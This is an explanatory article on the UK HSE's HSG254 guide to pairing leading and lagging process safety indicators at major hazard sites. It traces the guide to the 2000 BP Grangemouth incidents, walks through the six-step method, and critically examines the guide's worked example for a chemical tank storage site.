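# Dual assurance: the UK HSE's method of pairing leading and lagging process safety indicators (HSG254)

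## What are process safety indicators, and why did the UK regulator write a guide to them?

Process safety indicators are measurements that the operator of a refinery, chemical plant or fuel depot takes regularly to check whether its protections against fires, explosions and toxic releases still work. Examples are the number of overdue pressure vessel inspections and the monthly count of leaks from pipework. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), usually known by its series number, HSG254, is a guide to choosing indicators. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, produced it with the Chemical Industries Association, the trade body for chemical companies.

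The guide's main idea is dual assurance, in which a site identifies its critical risk control systems and gives each one a linked pair of measures. A risk control system is the part of a site's safety management that deals with a particular risk or activity, such as inspection and maintenance. The lagging indicator shows when the system has failed to deliver its expected safety outcome. The leading indicator shows whether people are carrying out the actions the system depends on.

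### Major hazard sites and the law

A major hazard site holds enough dangerous material for one accident to kill many people or badly damage the environment. In Great Britain such sites come under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH, which replaced a 1999 version on 1 June 2015. The regulations define a major accident as an event, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that arises from uncontrolled developments at the site, involves dangerous substances and leads to serious danger to people or the environment. An event can meet this definition even if nobody is hurt.

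*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to sites that hold enough of a dangerous substance. They set two thresholds for most substances: 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 for liquefied petroleum gas, and 2,500 and 25,000 for petrol and other petroleum products. A site that reaches the lower threshold is "lower tier", and one that reaches the higher threshold is "upper tier". If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds up the fractions, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. COMAH applies if any total is 1 or more. For example, a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia would be lower tier, because its total for toxicity is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1.

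Every operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and be able to demonstrate this to the authorities. It must also write a major accident prevention policy and carry it out through a safety management system. Upper-tier operators must also prepare an internal emergency plan and a safety report, which sets out the possible accidents and the measures against them. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that HSE usually enforces the regime with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales. Together they form the "competent authority", which must prohibit a site from operating if its preventive measures are seriously deficient.

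The law requires operators to monitor themselves but does not require them to use performance indicators. An operator's safety management system must contain procedures for checking continuously whether it is meeting its own objectives, and for reporting near misses, "particularly those involving failure of protective measures". Those procedures "could also include" performance indicators.

### Why a low injury rate says little about explosions

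The familiar measure of workplace safety is the lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. It is a reasonable measure of personal safety (protection against falls, trips, vehicle accidents and the like) but a poor measure of process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from a plant's processes).

Minor injuries happen often and do limited harm, whereas major accidents are rare and can do enormous harm, so an injury rate dominated by minor injuries hardly reflects the risk of a major accident. HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report, BP Grangemouth* (2003) makes this point and warns that such figures "may give a false impression of process safety performance". The causes also differ. Better gloves, handrails and traffic rules will reduce the injury rate, but they have no effect on a pipe that is corroding under its insulation.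 The corroding pipe doesn't add to the injury rate unless it bursts and injures someone.

Specialists largely agree on the distinction between personal and process safety, though they disagree about much else in this field. In *Thinking about process safety*, which critically examines HSE's guide among other texts, Hopkins (2009) calls this distinction relatively clear and instead questions the one between leading and lagging indicators. Injury figures are still useful. In *Performance Indicators*, Whewell, writing from the offshore regulator's side, insists on separating the two kinds of risk but accepts that employers should keep measuring both.

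### Grangemouth, May and June 2000

HSE decided to act because of events at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, which had three serious incidents within two weeks, each of which could have killed people. An oil refinery, petrochemical plants and a processing terminal for North Sea oil and gas shared the 700-hectare site, which was among the largest of the roughly 950 COMAH sites in the country.

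On 29 May an underground power cable failed. Someone had damaged it earlier while digging a trench for a new one. The local circuit breaker should have cut off the faulty section, but it did not operate because small plastic connectors had isolated its relay. Breakers elsewhere tripped instead, and large parts of the complex lost power. According to Dyer, in *Lessons from Grangemouth*, the connectors may have been there since tests in the 1980s, though the investigators found it hard to see how later tests could have missed them.

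The power cut stopped the drainage pumps, and water flooded the tunnels that carried steam pipes beneath a public road. To inspect the pipes safely, staff closed a steam trap, which drains condensed water from the line, and nobody reopened it. Water built up, a trapped bubble of steam collapsed, and on 7 June the surge of pressure burst an 18-inch steam main and threw debris across the road. The only person hurt was a member of the public 300 metres away, who tripped over the dog they were walking and injured their ribs.

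The power cut had also shut down the catalytic cracker, the unit that turns heavy oil into lighter fuels. During its restart on 10 June a pipe connection broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons formed a cloud that caught fire. It took about seven hours to put the fire out. The broken connection dated from the 1950s. Its designers had specified the right type, but fitters had installed a different one and covered it with insulation. Later alterations left the pipework badly supported, and repeated shutdowns and restarts in the late 1990s probably fatigued the metal. Dyer reports that the four or five workers close by escaped death or serious injury because of where they were standing, how the fire developed and their own presence of mind.

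Something was already defective before each of these incidents. A relay had been disabled, a trap had been shut days earlier, and a joint had been made wrongly some forty years earlier. An injury rate could not have revealed any of these defects.

BP pleaded guilty to two charges at Falkirk Sheriff Court on 18 January 2002. The court fined BP Chemicals £250,000 over the steam main and BP's refinery company £750,000 over the fire. The sheriff spoke of a "gross dereliction" of duty. The power failure led to no charge because the evidence did not meet the criminal standard of proof.

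HSE published its findings in August 2003, after the legal proceedings ended. BP had reduced personal injuries to a very low level, which the investigators called a "real and commendable success". But people at the site had not properly distinguished that success from the control of major hazards, and they thought the site was safer than other evidence suggested. Managers drew wrong conclusions from lost-time figures and had no key performance indicators for loss of containment, the unplanned release of material from the vessel, pipe or tank holding it. The investigators concluded that managers at the complex and in the wider BP group "did not detect and intervene early enough on deteriorating performance". They had found similar tendencies in comparable businesses.

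Travers, the head of HSE's chemical industries strategy unit, states this finding more bluntly in a set of slides, *Key Performance Indicators*. He writes that research had shown that senior managers had an overwhelming belief in the design of their systems, did not recognise that controls decay, and had no way to discover decay "short of catastrophic failure". The indicators that companies did use for process safety were all lagging. Travers does not identify the research, so his account is best read as the regulator's general diagnosis of the industry, not as a finding about BP.

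People who looked for the decline at Grangemouth could see it. HSE had raised its concerns with the site's management in November 1999, and a newly appointed director had accepted them and begun a programme of improvement. But BP lacked a regular measurement that would have shown senior managers the problems years earlier.

### From the investigation to the guide

HSE concluded from this that companies across the industry should develop key performance indicators for major hazards and use them to monitor and report on process safety. HSE's 2006 guide explains how to do this. In the foreword, the head of HSE's chemical industries division traces the work to the publication of the Grangemouth report and names no other accident.

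HSE had called for process safety indicators in 2003, and British companies were using them well before 2005. The guide did not grow out of the two famous accidents that came just before its publication: the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people in March 2005, and the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London on 11 December that year. The Energy Institute, a professional body, published *A framework for the use of key performance indicators of major hazards* (2005), written for refineries, in the same month as Buncefield, too soon to be a reaction to it.

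BP's Grangemouth complex acted early, setting up a process safety committee in September 2000. Macnaughton and Watson (2004), writing from inside the company in *Lessons from Grangemouth*, explain that it was separate from the occupational safety committee because the two agendas had so little in common. By 2003 the committee was tracking ten measures, including overdue inspections, leaks, the closing of audit actions, and drawings and documents not yet updated after changes to the plant. Personal injury frequency remained one of the ten.

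Two of those measures already worked as a pair. Compliance with the inspection programme showed whether inspectors were doing their work (an "input" measure, in the paper's terms), and the number of leaks from the fabric of the equipment showed whether that work was succeeding (an "output" measure). Leaks fell considerably from the start of 2002, then levelled off towards the end of 2003, even though the inspections were being done. The committee asked why, and the inspection team traced most of the remaining leaks to fatigue in small-bore pipes and to corrosion under insulation. The account is BP's own and covers pinhole leaks, not major accidents, but it shows, two years before the guide, how a mismatch between paired indicators can prompt engineers to look for a cause.

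### Monitoring, barriers and audits

HSE built the method on the distinction between active and reactive monitoring, which British safety management already used. Active monitoring checks that people are doing what they should, so it gives feedback before anything has gone wrong. Reactive monitoring uses incidents to find the weaknesses behind them. In the guide, a leading indicator is a form of active monitoring confined to a few critical systems, and a lagging indicator is a form of reactive monitoring.

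The term "lagging" is more likely to mislead than "leading", because an event can count towards a lagging indicator without injury, damage or even a leak, provided that an important control failed. HSE's reason is that pure chance often determines whether a failed system causes a minor upset or a catastrophe, so counting only harmful events would miss useful warnings. For the Grangemouth circuit breaker, a leading indicator would be the share of relay tests completed correctly and on time. A lagging indicator would be the number of breakers that failed to trip when a fault occurred, including failures that caused no power cut.

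HSE's approach draws on a model of accidents from the psychologist James Reason's book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason pictures an organisation's defences as a row of barriers, each with holes in it. A major accident happens when the holes line up and a chain of events passes through all of them. In HSE's version, each risk control system is one barrier. Leading indicators summarise routine checks that find holes before an incident exposes them, while lagging indicators reveal holes that an incident or near miss has exposed. Every system deteriorates if left alone, so the aim is to find holes in single barriers while the others still hold. HSE cautions that one serious failing in one critical barrier can be enough for a major accident. Grangemouth also suggests that trouble in one place can strain several parts of a site at once, since a single power failure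 there disabled the drainage pumps and forced the cracker to shut down and restart.

HSE places indicators between two kinds of check that companies already used: formal audits, and workplace inspections and safety observations. Audits are thorough but infrequent, so a control can decay badly between them. They may also concentrate on whether the right system exists rather than whether it works. Inspections and observations happen much more often. Indicators provide regular figures on a small number of critical systems. They do not replace audits, but the two can inform each other. An audit may uncover a weakness that deserves its own indicator, and a worrying indicator may help auditors decide where to look.

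### The guide's standing

HSG254 carries HSE's usual notice that the guidance "is not compulsory" and that companies are free to take other action. Under the same notice, a company that follows the guidance will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it as illustrating good practice. This gives the guide practical weight even though it is voluntary. An operator without such indicators can expect an inspector to ask how it knows that its controls work, and HSE's foreword announced that reviews of performance would feature increasingly in inspections. HSE's view of the indicators themselves is also firmer than the notice suggests. Travers, in *The Implementation of Effective Key Performance Indicators for Major Hazard Enterprises*, describes leading and lagging indicators for major hazards as an essential part of an organisation's management arrangements.

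HSE wrote the guide for senior managers and safety professionals at sites that already have a safety management system. Its six-step procedure is therefore for checking existing controls, not designing new ones. HSE also says the general model would suit other enterprises that need high assurance that their systems and procedures keep working as intended.

The 2006 text is still the current edition. HSE's catalogue page, updated on 7 August 2025, lists no later edition and offers the guide as a free download. The guide's legal references are out of date. It cites the 1999 version of COMAH and uses the term "top-tier" for sites that the 2015 regulations call "upper tier".

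## How does the six-step method work?

The procedure starts from the accidents a site could have and ends with a short, regular report to its senior managers. The site organises people to do the work, decides the scope, sets lagging indicators, sets leading indicators, sets up data collection and reporting, and reviews the results. Plastica, a lower-tier COMAH company, follows the same six steps in its manual for senior managers. A company that already has indicators can use the steps to look for gaps instead of starting again.

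### What the two indicators measure

Every indicator belongs to a particular risk control system. HSE defines a leading indicator as one that requires "a routine systematic check that key actions or activities are undertaken as intended". Leading indicators measure the inputs to the system, such as inspections and tests. A lagging indicator measures the output and shows "when a desired safety outcome has failed, or has not been achieved".

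HSE also sorts indicators by whether a routine check or an incident reveals the weakness. The two ways of sorting them usually give the same result, though critics have found cases where they conflict.

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that "lead" and "lag" are relative to a particular control. When an alarm fails to sound, the failure is a lagging event for the alarm system but an early warning for the tank that the alarm protects, which may not have spilled anything yet.

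### Step 1: Set up the organisation

The company first decides who will do the work. HSE recommends a "steward or champion", usually a safety professional, who makes the business case, coordinates the work and finds out what other companies are doing. The job includes persuading colleagues, many of whom will not see at first why the company needs indicators.

In a large company, a team does the work because it is too much for one person. A team also brings in employees who know from experience how a system decays or stops working. At an upper-tier site, it should include people familiar with the safety report. A busy company may add a steering committee to check that the indicators match its priorities.

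Senior managers have to take part because they are ultimately responsible for the risks and are the "main customers" for the information. Directors and managers need to agree that the chosen indicators will give them enough information to be satisfied that process safety risks are under control. They can't judge this until the team has proposed some indicators, so they have to stay involved through the later steps. *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008), which describes HSE's experience of promoting the guide, calls senior management's commitment the most important step in making a programme work.

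### Step 2: Decide the scope

The team next chooses whether the indicators will cover a single plant, a site or the whole company. Indicators for one plant can be very specific, while those for a company have to be general enough to apply to all its sites.

The team then identifies what can go wrong. At an upper-tier site, the safety report already describes the controls against major accidents. Elsewhere, the team writes its own accident scenarios by considering how the site stores, uses and moves dangerous substances. For each scenario, it looks for the immediate cause, meaning the physical mechanism that makes the equipment fail. HSE's examples are wear, corrosion, damage, too much or too little pressure, and fire or explosion. Travers, a consultant who had helped to write the guide, gives a longer list in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator* (2016). That list is based on HSE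 research at chemical plants and adds abnormal temperatures, abnormal liquid levels and human error.

The team should also use near misses, audits and inspections to look at places with known problems. HSE advises including workforce representatives in the team. The scope is right if it covers the main process safety risks and any area where managers need more assurance. Starting from accident scenarios makes it harder for the team to choose indicators just because the data is readily available. In Step 4, the team also uses the scenarios to check its decisions about which parts of each system to monitor.

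### Step 3: State the outcome, then set the lagging indicator

For each scenario, the team lists the risk control systems that prevent the accident or limit its effects. These systems overlap, so HSE suggests a matrix that sets them against the causes of failure. Planned inspection and maintenance, for example, is the most obvious system for controlling wear.

The team then writes down what each system delivers when it succeeds, which is the desired safety outcome. HSE offers three questions to help:

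- Why do we have this system?
- What does it deliver in terms of safety?
- What would happen if we didn't have it?

For inspection and maintenance, the desired outcome could be that no safety-critical equipment fails because its parts have worn out. The lagging indicator would then be the number of times wear contributed to the failure of such equipment. One lagging indicator should be enough if the outcome is clear.

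HSE insists that a site cannot find indicators of success until it has clearly identified what success is. For example, a permit-to-work system requires someone to authorise dangerous maintenance before it starts and specify the precautions. Suppose a fitter has a signed permit but opens a pipe that nobody has isolated. The system succeeded if its purpose is to make sure that every job has a permit, but it failed if its purpose is to make sure that the precautions are in place while people work. Managers can't agree on whether to count the event as a failure until they agree on the system's purpose.

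Travers says this confusion is common. He finds that people who run permit systems struggle to finish the sentence "we have a permit to work system in order to…?", or to agree on how it should end. He defines the outcome as people obtaining permission before high-risk maintenance begins and following the permit's safeguards and isolations in full. The outcome for competence is even harder to define, because some companies think of competence as the process of training people. Travers defines it as people performing tasks to the required standard.

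The leading indicators also depend on the outcome, which is another reason to begin with it. An activity is critical only if the outcome depends on it, so a team that hasn't settled the outcome can't tell which activities to measure and may end up counting whatever the company already does. For example, the measure of competence Travers has seen most often is the number of people who have attended a particular course, which doesn't show whether any of them can do the job safely.

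HSE advises teams to word the outcome positively but usually to count failures. Success should be the normal result, so counting only the exceptions limits the data to collect. The company should investigate each failure and apply the lessons throughout its operations. The count can't replace that investigation because, as Travers and colleagues note, lagging figures show that a control has failed but not why.

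The team still has to decide how bad a deviation must be before it counts. Travers and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at the smallest event that the site can reasonably detect. Travers later illustrated this with the filling of a tank. Filling succeeds if the liquid stays at the planned level, which is below the high-level alarm. If the liquid rises above the planned level but does not reach the alarm, the filling system has already failed, because it was designed to work without the alarm. Counting these small overshoots lets engineers correct the filling system before a larger error leaves them relying on an alarm that might not work. It also gives them enough events to see a trend, though they have more events to investigate.

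### Step 4: Find the critical elements and set leading indicators

A risk control system has too many parts for a site to monitor them all. HSE gives three questions for finding the critical ones:

- Which activities must people do correctly every single time?
- Which parts of the system are liable to deteriorate?
- Which activities do people carry out most often?

The Grangemouth steam trap illustrates the first question, since staff only had to forget it once for water to build up in the main. The second covers things like instruments that drift out of adjustment and procedures that go out of date. HSE doesn't explain the third, but a frequent task presents more chances for error and produces more data.

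These are prompts for judgement, and HSE doesn't say how to weigh them against each other or whether an activity has to meet all three. They help a team set aside one-off tasks. For instance, defining which jobs need a permit is important, but the definition is unlikely to decay once someone has done it properly. Travers makes this more explicit in a later list of questions, where he asks which inputs vary and which are fixed.

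The team sets a leading indicator for each critical element it decides to monitor. For inspection and maintenance, this could be the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule.

#### Tolerances

Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the limit beyond which a deviation is reported to senior management. Suppose a site tracks the percentage of safety-critical maintenance jobs that are overdue. If the tolerance is zero, a single overdue job triggers a report. If the tolerance is 5% and 200 jobs are due, ten overdue jobs are acceptable and the eleventh triggers a report. HSE accepts that a company may allow some slippage and does not recommend a figure.

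The management team sets the tolerance, not the person responsible for the activity. HSE's reason is that the tolerance determines when managers step in, so they should make that decision themselves. A maintenance manager who set the tolerance would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be deciding how large their own backlog could grow before anyone senior heard about it. Travers's slides on the background to the guide list a management system that "discouraged reporting of bad news" among the problems at Grangemouth. A tolerance fixed in advance makes bad news less awkward to report, because the person reporting it is following a rule.

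Managers must then act on the report, since otherwise, as HSE puts it, there is "little point" in collecting the figures.

The 2006 guide sets tolerances only for leading indicators, because every lagging failure already calls for an investigation. Travers and colleagues set tolerances for both kinds. This makes sense if a lagging indicator counts very small deviations, such as tanks filled slightly too high. Senior managers don't need to hear about each one, but they do need to know if they are becoming more frequent.

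#### How many indicators to keep

The first attempt at Steps 3 and 4 usually produces more indicators than a site can use. HSE suggests keeping one lagging indicator and at most two leading indicators for each risk control system, and monitoring only a few critical systems. A site with nine such systems would have between 18 and 27 indicators. HSE suggests this limit because busy managers lose interest in a long list, and because collecting and analysing data is expensive.

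To choose among the candidates, the team asks, among other things:

- whether people could easily detect the event or the correct operation of the control;
- how often they could measure it, and how quickly the control might deteriorate;
- whether the indicator would reveal abnormal conditions before a serious event;
- whether the leading indicators link to the lagging one;
- whether the site already records the information.

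HSE puts the question about existing records last. The question is sensible, but a team that asked it first would go back to measuring whatever was convenient.

Travers adds an order of priority, starting with controls on the physical conditions that can break the plant open, such as pressure, level and corrosion. Permits to work and the management of changes to the plant come next. He ranks counts of outstanding audit actions lower because he thinks they are much less useful than measures of these front-line controls.

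The limit leaves some controls without an indicator. HSE says a problem in one system should therefore prompt a wider review. This helps if several systems are deteriorating together, perhaps because the site is short of staff, but if the only one deteriorating has no indicator, no indicator will prompt a review and the site has to rely on its audits and inspections.

### Step 5: Collect the data and report it

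The team now checks that the site has the data for each indicator or can start to collect it. Most of the data usually exists, for example in quality or production records, but the site may not have brought it together. HSE says one person should ideally gather the figures, write the reports and alert others when an indicator passes its tolerance.

The report should fit on a single sheet and show trends as well as deviations. It can use traffic-light colours, with green for satisfactory, yellow for a slight deviation and red for a large one. Each lagging indicator should appear with its leading indicators, so that managers can see whether the results change with the work. HSE says senior managers should receive the report regularly but does not set an interval.

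#### From plant to site to company

In a company with several sites, the results pass up through the levels chosen in Step 2. HSE illustrates this with traffic lights for each risk control system. If permit to work is red at one plant, the site's indicator for that system could also be red, even if every other plant is green. One red site would then be enough to turn the company's indicator red. A director would see which system had a problem and could trace it to the plant.

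This rule stops a good average from hiding one dangerous plant, but the more plants a company has, the more often its indicators will be red. If each of 20 plants independently had a 5% chance of a red in a given month, the chance of at least one red would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Directors who saw red most months might stop paying attention.

As an alternative, HSE suggests that a site can give more weight to the systems that matter most at each plant. In its illustration, staff competence has a weight of 3 at one plant, permit to work has 2 and the other systems have 1. At another plant, inspection and maintenance might matter most. The site can use the heavily weighted systems as "index" indicators and bias its overall result towards them. HSE gives no formula for this, and weighting can keep a red result in a minor system from showing in the overall result.

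### Step 6: Review the indicators

Senior managers routinely review performance against each risk. Every few years, the company should check that the indicators still cover its main risks, since it may have introduced a dangerous new process, altered the plant or lost experienced staff. It should also review the tolerances, because the first ones may be too strict or too lenient.

Operators can also make their indicators more demanding as they gain experience. Travers and colleagues suggest that a site might start with the percentage of staff trained in a critical task, then move to the percentage who do the task safely when observed. They also advise operators to vary the figures reported to senior managers, in case people start to treat an area differently because it is being measured.

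#### When the two indicators disagree

In the review, managers compare the leading and lagging indicators for each system. HSE interprets two of the four possible combinations.

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | HSE's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | None given |
| Poor | Good | The site is measuring in the wrong place |
| Good | Poor | The control is ineffective |
| Poor | Poor | None given |

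HSE probably leaves out the two cases where the indicators agree because they seem obvious. If both indicators are good, together they provide the assurance the method is named for. If both are poor, people are neglecting the work and the control is failing, so the first remedy is to do the work properly.

When the leading indicators are poor but the outcome is good, HSE thinks the leading indicators are probably too far from the control that matters. For example, a site might be counting how many people have finished induction training when safety depends on their skill in a particular process. The remedy is to find a better indicator.

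Managers should be careful with this reading, because the warning may be genuine. Hopkins observes that a site can fall behind with its tests while all its equipment still works. The backlog matters because nobody would know if the equipment stopped working, and where failures are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that all is well. HSE says only that its explanation is "likely", and Step 4 still requires managers to follow up any leading indicator that has passed its tolerance, which they should do before replacing it.

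When the leading indicators are good but the outcome is poor, people are doing the work but it isn't preventing failures. HSE summarises this as "doing the wrong thing". BP's inspection team at Grangemouth faced this when leaks stopped falling even though inspections were on schedule.

HSE accepts this second reading only if the leading indicators are closely linked to the control. Otherwise, good figures might only mean that people are doing something irrelevant well. *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, gives different advice for a similar case. When leading metrics improve but lagging ones don't, it recommends reviewing the metrics, because the company may need different leading ones. Managers therefore have to check whether the indicator measures something the outcome depends on before they conclude that the control has to change.

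## What indicators does the method give for a chemical storage site?

HSE ends its guide by working through Steps 2 to 4 for an upper-tier COMAH site that stores liquid chemicals for other companies. HSE starts with the accidents that could happen at the site and arrives at 24 indicators.

### The site and what can go wrong there

The company has two tank farms of 80 tanks each, which used to be separate businesses. Most products arrive by ship at a jetty on a canal. Company staff connect the ship to the shore with flexible hoses, and the liquid flows to the tanks through fixed pipelines that cross a field and a small public road. It leaves in road tankers, which the customers' contract drivers fill themselves. The site works day and night, and staff often have to empty and clean a tank before it can hold a different product. The stock includes petrol, hexane, methanol, styrene and 98% sulphuric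 acid.

HSE groups the accident scenarios by place. At the tanks, liquid could escape into the bund (the walled or banked area that catches spills) or beyond it, and a fire could start in a tank, in the bund or outside it. The pipelines from the dock could leak or catch fire, and a road tanker could leak, burn or explode during filling.

Seven "challenges to plant integrity" could cause these accidents: wear, corrosion, damage, too much or too little pressure, fire and explosion, overfilling, and other accidental releases, such as when someone leaves a valve open.

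HSE then looks for the causes of each challenge, because the causes determine which controls matter. Mild steel tanks corrode in the open air, so they need inspection and maintenance. A tank can also corrode if someone pumps in a product that reacts with the residue of the last one. Preventing that depends on clear procedures, competent staff and good communication, so these also count as controls against corrosion.

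### The risk control matrix

The matrix sets the seven challenges against the site's risk control systems and breaks most of the systems down into tasks. Staff competence, for example, includes choosing a compatible tank, choosing one with enough room and coupling the hoses correctly. HSE also lists the main systems for each challenge, which gives this simpler matrix:

| Risk control system | Wear | Corrosion | Damage | Pressure | Fire and explosion | Overfilling | Accidental release |
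|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and maintenance | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Staff competence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Operating procedures | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Instrumentation and alarms | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Plant change | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Plant design | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Communication | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Permit to work | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Earth bonding | | | | | ✓ | | |
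| Workplace transport | | | ✓ | | | | |

The tenth system HSE carries forward is emergency arrangements, which limit the consequences of any of these events. The matrix is meant to help the team decide which systems matter most, but it has no scoring rule. Counting ticks would be misleading because earth bonding, which carries static electricity to the ground, has only one tick, even though a spark at a petrol loading point could destroy a road tanker.

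Workplace transport is listed as a control against damage but isn't one of the ten systems, and HSE doesn't explain why. It has no indicator, although the causes of damage include vehicle collisions and tankers driving away with a hose still attached. Staff competence covers part of this risk, because the full matrix includes driver error. But the desired outcome for competence refers to "operators and contractors", while the leading indicator counts only "staff". A site that copied the indicator would have to decide whether to include its customers' drivers.

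### Inspection and maintenance

HSE lists five desired safety outcomes for this system and derives a possible lagging indicator from each. It also identifies four critical elements: specifying what to inspect and how often, inspecting on time, fixing faults on time and to the design standard, and keeping a log that shows trends. From these elements it derives four possible leading indicators, and the team can keep two of them.

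| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Lagging** | | |
| Unexpected losses of containment from failed hoses, couplings, pumps, valves, flanges, pipes, tanks or instruments | Chosen | Covers the widest range of equipment where problems are likely |
| Losses of containment from blocked tank vents | Rejected | The chosen indicator can include them as tank failures |
| Fires or explosions from static electricity | Rejected | Rare, and the cause is hard to establish |
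| Fires or explosions from faulty electrical equipment | Rejected | Too rare to be useful |
| Fires or explosions where detection or fire-fighting equipment failed | Rejected | Rare, and better covered under emergency arrangements |
| **Leading** | | |
| Safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected | Chosen | Shows how reliable the equipment is |
| Maintenance actions completed on time | Chosen | Shows any backlog of faults |
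| Inspections completed on schedule | Rejected | Further from the desired outcome than equipment performance |
| Fault trending completed on schedule | Rejected | May not show that anyone is fixing the problems |

HSE rejects the share of inspections completed on schedule as an indicator, though it acknowledges that the measure is common. Hopkins explains that this measure isn't enough because a site can keep strictly to its testing schedule and still find that many of the items fail.

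HSE also argues that a separate measure of the inspection schedule is unnecessary, because the site will have to complete its scheduled inspections to find out how the equipment performs. This doesn't follow, because the site can calculate the percentage from whatever it has inspected. Suppose 100 items are due, and inspectors examine 60 and find 57 in good order. The indicator is 95%, but managers learn nothing about the other 40. The measure of maintenance actions has the same gap, since a fault that nobody has found can't produce an overdue repair. Hopkins considers both the timeliness of the tests and their results relevant.

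The lagging indicator is also narrower than an example HSE gave for the same system earlier in the guide, which counted any failure of safety-critical equipment due to wear. This one counts a failure only if something escapes, so a worn pump that seizes without leaking doesn't count. The broader version would give a site more events to learn from.

### Instrumentation and alarms

The single desired outcome of this system is that safety-critical instruments and alarms correctly indicate when conditions go beyond safe limits. Three of the four possible lagging indicators count the results of a failed instrument or alarm: overfilled tanks or road tankers, tanks or tankers at the wrong pressure, and transfers at the wrong rate or pressure. The fourth counts the instruments and alarms that fail to operate as designed, "either in use or during testing". HSE chooses the fourth because it includes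 the other three and also counts failures that cause no loss of containment.

There are also four possible leading indicators:

- the percentage of instruments and alarms that correctly indicate process conditions;
- the percentage that activate at the desired set point;
- the percentage of functional tests completed on schedule;
- the percentage of repairs completed on schedule.

HSE chooses the last two as the "main inputs" that keep the instruments and alarms working. It drops the first two, which measure whether the devices work, because the testing and maintenance system will cover them.

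For maintenance, HSE prefers to measure how equipment performs rather than whether inspections are completed, but it does the reverse for alarms. For emergency arrangements, it again favours measuring performance, and rejects the percentage of exercises completed on schedule because this "doesn't provide information on the function of the system".

The choice for alarms is easier to defend when the indicators are read together. Managers learn whether technicians did the tests and, because the lagging indicator includes failures during testing, how many faults they found. The maintenance indicators don't show whether the tests were done. But Hopkins points out that the method is inconsistent, because an item that fails a routine test affects a leading indicator under maintenance and a lagging indicator under alarms.

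The lagging indicator also combines alarm failures found during tests with failures that leave operators without a warning while a tank is overfilling. Managers need to tell these apart because a technician who finds a dead alarm during a test can repair it before anyone needs it. A site can keep HSE's indicator and report the two numbers separately.

### The final set of indicators

HSE makes similar choices for the other systems. It drops measures of one-off tasks and sets no indicators for earth bonding because the site should check this as part of inspection and maintenance. That leaves nine systems, with nine lagging and 15 leading indicators:

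| System | Lagging indicator: number of… | Leading indicators: percentage of… |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and maintenance | unexpected losses of containment from failed hoses, couplings, pumps, valves, flanges, pipes, tanks or instruments | safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested; maintenance actions completed on time |
| Staff competence | product transfers that don't go as planned because staff lack the necessary understanding, knowledge or experience | staff involved in transfers who have the required competence |
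| Operating procedures | product transfers that don't go as planned because procedures are incorrect or unclear | procedures reviewed and revised on time |
| Instrumentation and alarms | safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail in use or during testing | functional tests completed on schedule; repairs completed on schedule |
| Plant change | times equipment is below standard because of deficiencies in plant change | changes with an adequate risk assessment beforehand; changes authorised beforehand |
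| Communication | product transfers that don't go as planned because communication breaks down | transfers authorised before they start; checks after transfer that pumps have stopped and valves are closed |
| Permit to work | incidents that could damage plant because of a failure to control high-risk maintenance | permits that adequately specify hazards, risks and controls; work that follows the permit conditions |
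| Plant design | breakdowns, losses of containment or failures of safety-critical equipment to which poor design contributed | safety-critical equipment that meets current design standards or codes |
| Emergency arrangements | parts of the emergency procedure that don't perform as designed | shutdown and isolation systems that work when tested; staff and contractors who take the correct action in an emergency |

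The example sets no tolerances, so a site that adopted this list would have to set its own.

### Errors and gaps

Two of the entries conflict with the pages that explain them. For plant design, HSE chooses the percentage of safety-critical equipment that meets current standards, but it also rejects almost the same measure because it is a one-off check. This is probably an editing mistake. New equipment is checked only once, but HSE chose the indicator because old equipment can fall behind as standards change.

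For plant change, the table's indicator is the percentage of changes that had an adequate risk assessment beforehand. The explanatory page instead gives the percentage of completed actions from hazard and operability studies, in which a team works out systematically how a process could depart from its design. The two measures can give very different results, because if engineers alter a pipe without a study, there are no actions to complete and the second measure doesn't fall. The table's version is better, and it matches HSE's earlier list of candidates and the heading of its justification.

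HSE also leaves out checks after a plant change to stay within the limit of two leading indicators, although it says these checks are important and fairly easy to measure. A check of the finished work might have found the wrongly installed pipe connection at Grangemouth. That mistake could have happened even if a risk assessment and an authorisation beforehand were both in order.

Some equipment ends up without a leading indicator when HSE moves it from one system to another. Under maintenance, HSE leaves fire-fighting equipment to emergency arrangements. There it considers measuring how often the fire pumps start when tested, but decides that "the first indicator" would already capture this. The first leading indicator covers shutdown and isolation systems, which don't include fire pumps. The lagging indicator would count a failed pump, but the site has no leading indicator for the pumps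 unless it classes them as safety-critical equipment under maintenance. The same is true of earth bonding, which HSE puts under inspection and maintenance in the matrix but leaves out of the safety-critical equipment it names for the maintenance indicators.

HSE rejects time limits as an indicator for permits to work because authorisation before work starts is more critical. But it doesn't include authorisation among the candidate or chosen indicators.

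The indicator for operating procedures is the percentage reviewed on time. It measures whether a review took place, and a reviewer can sign off a confusing procedure on time. HSE nevertheless says that it is the only candidate indicator that measures the quality of a procedure already in use.

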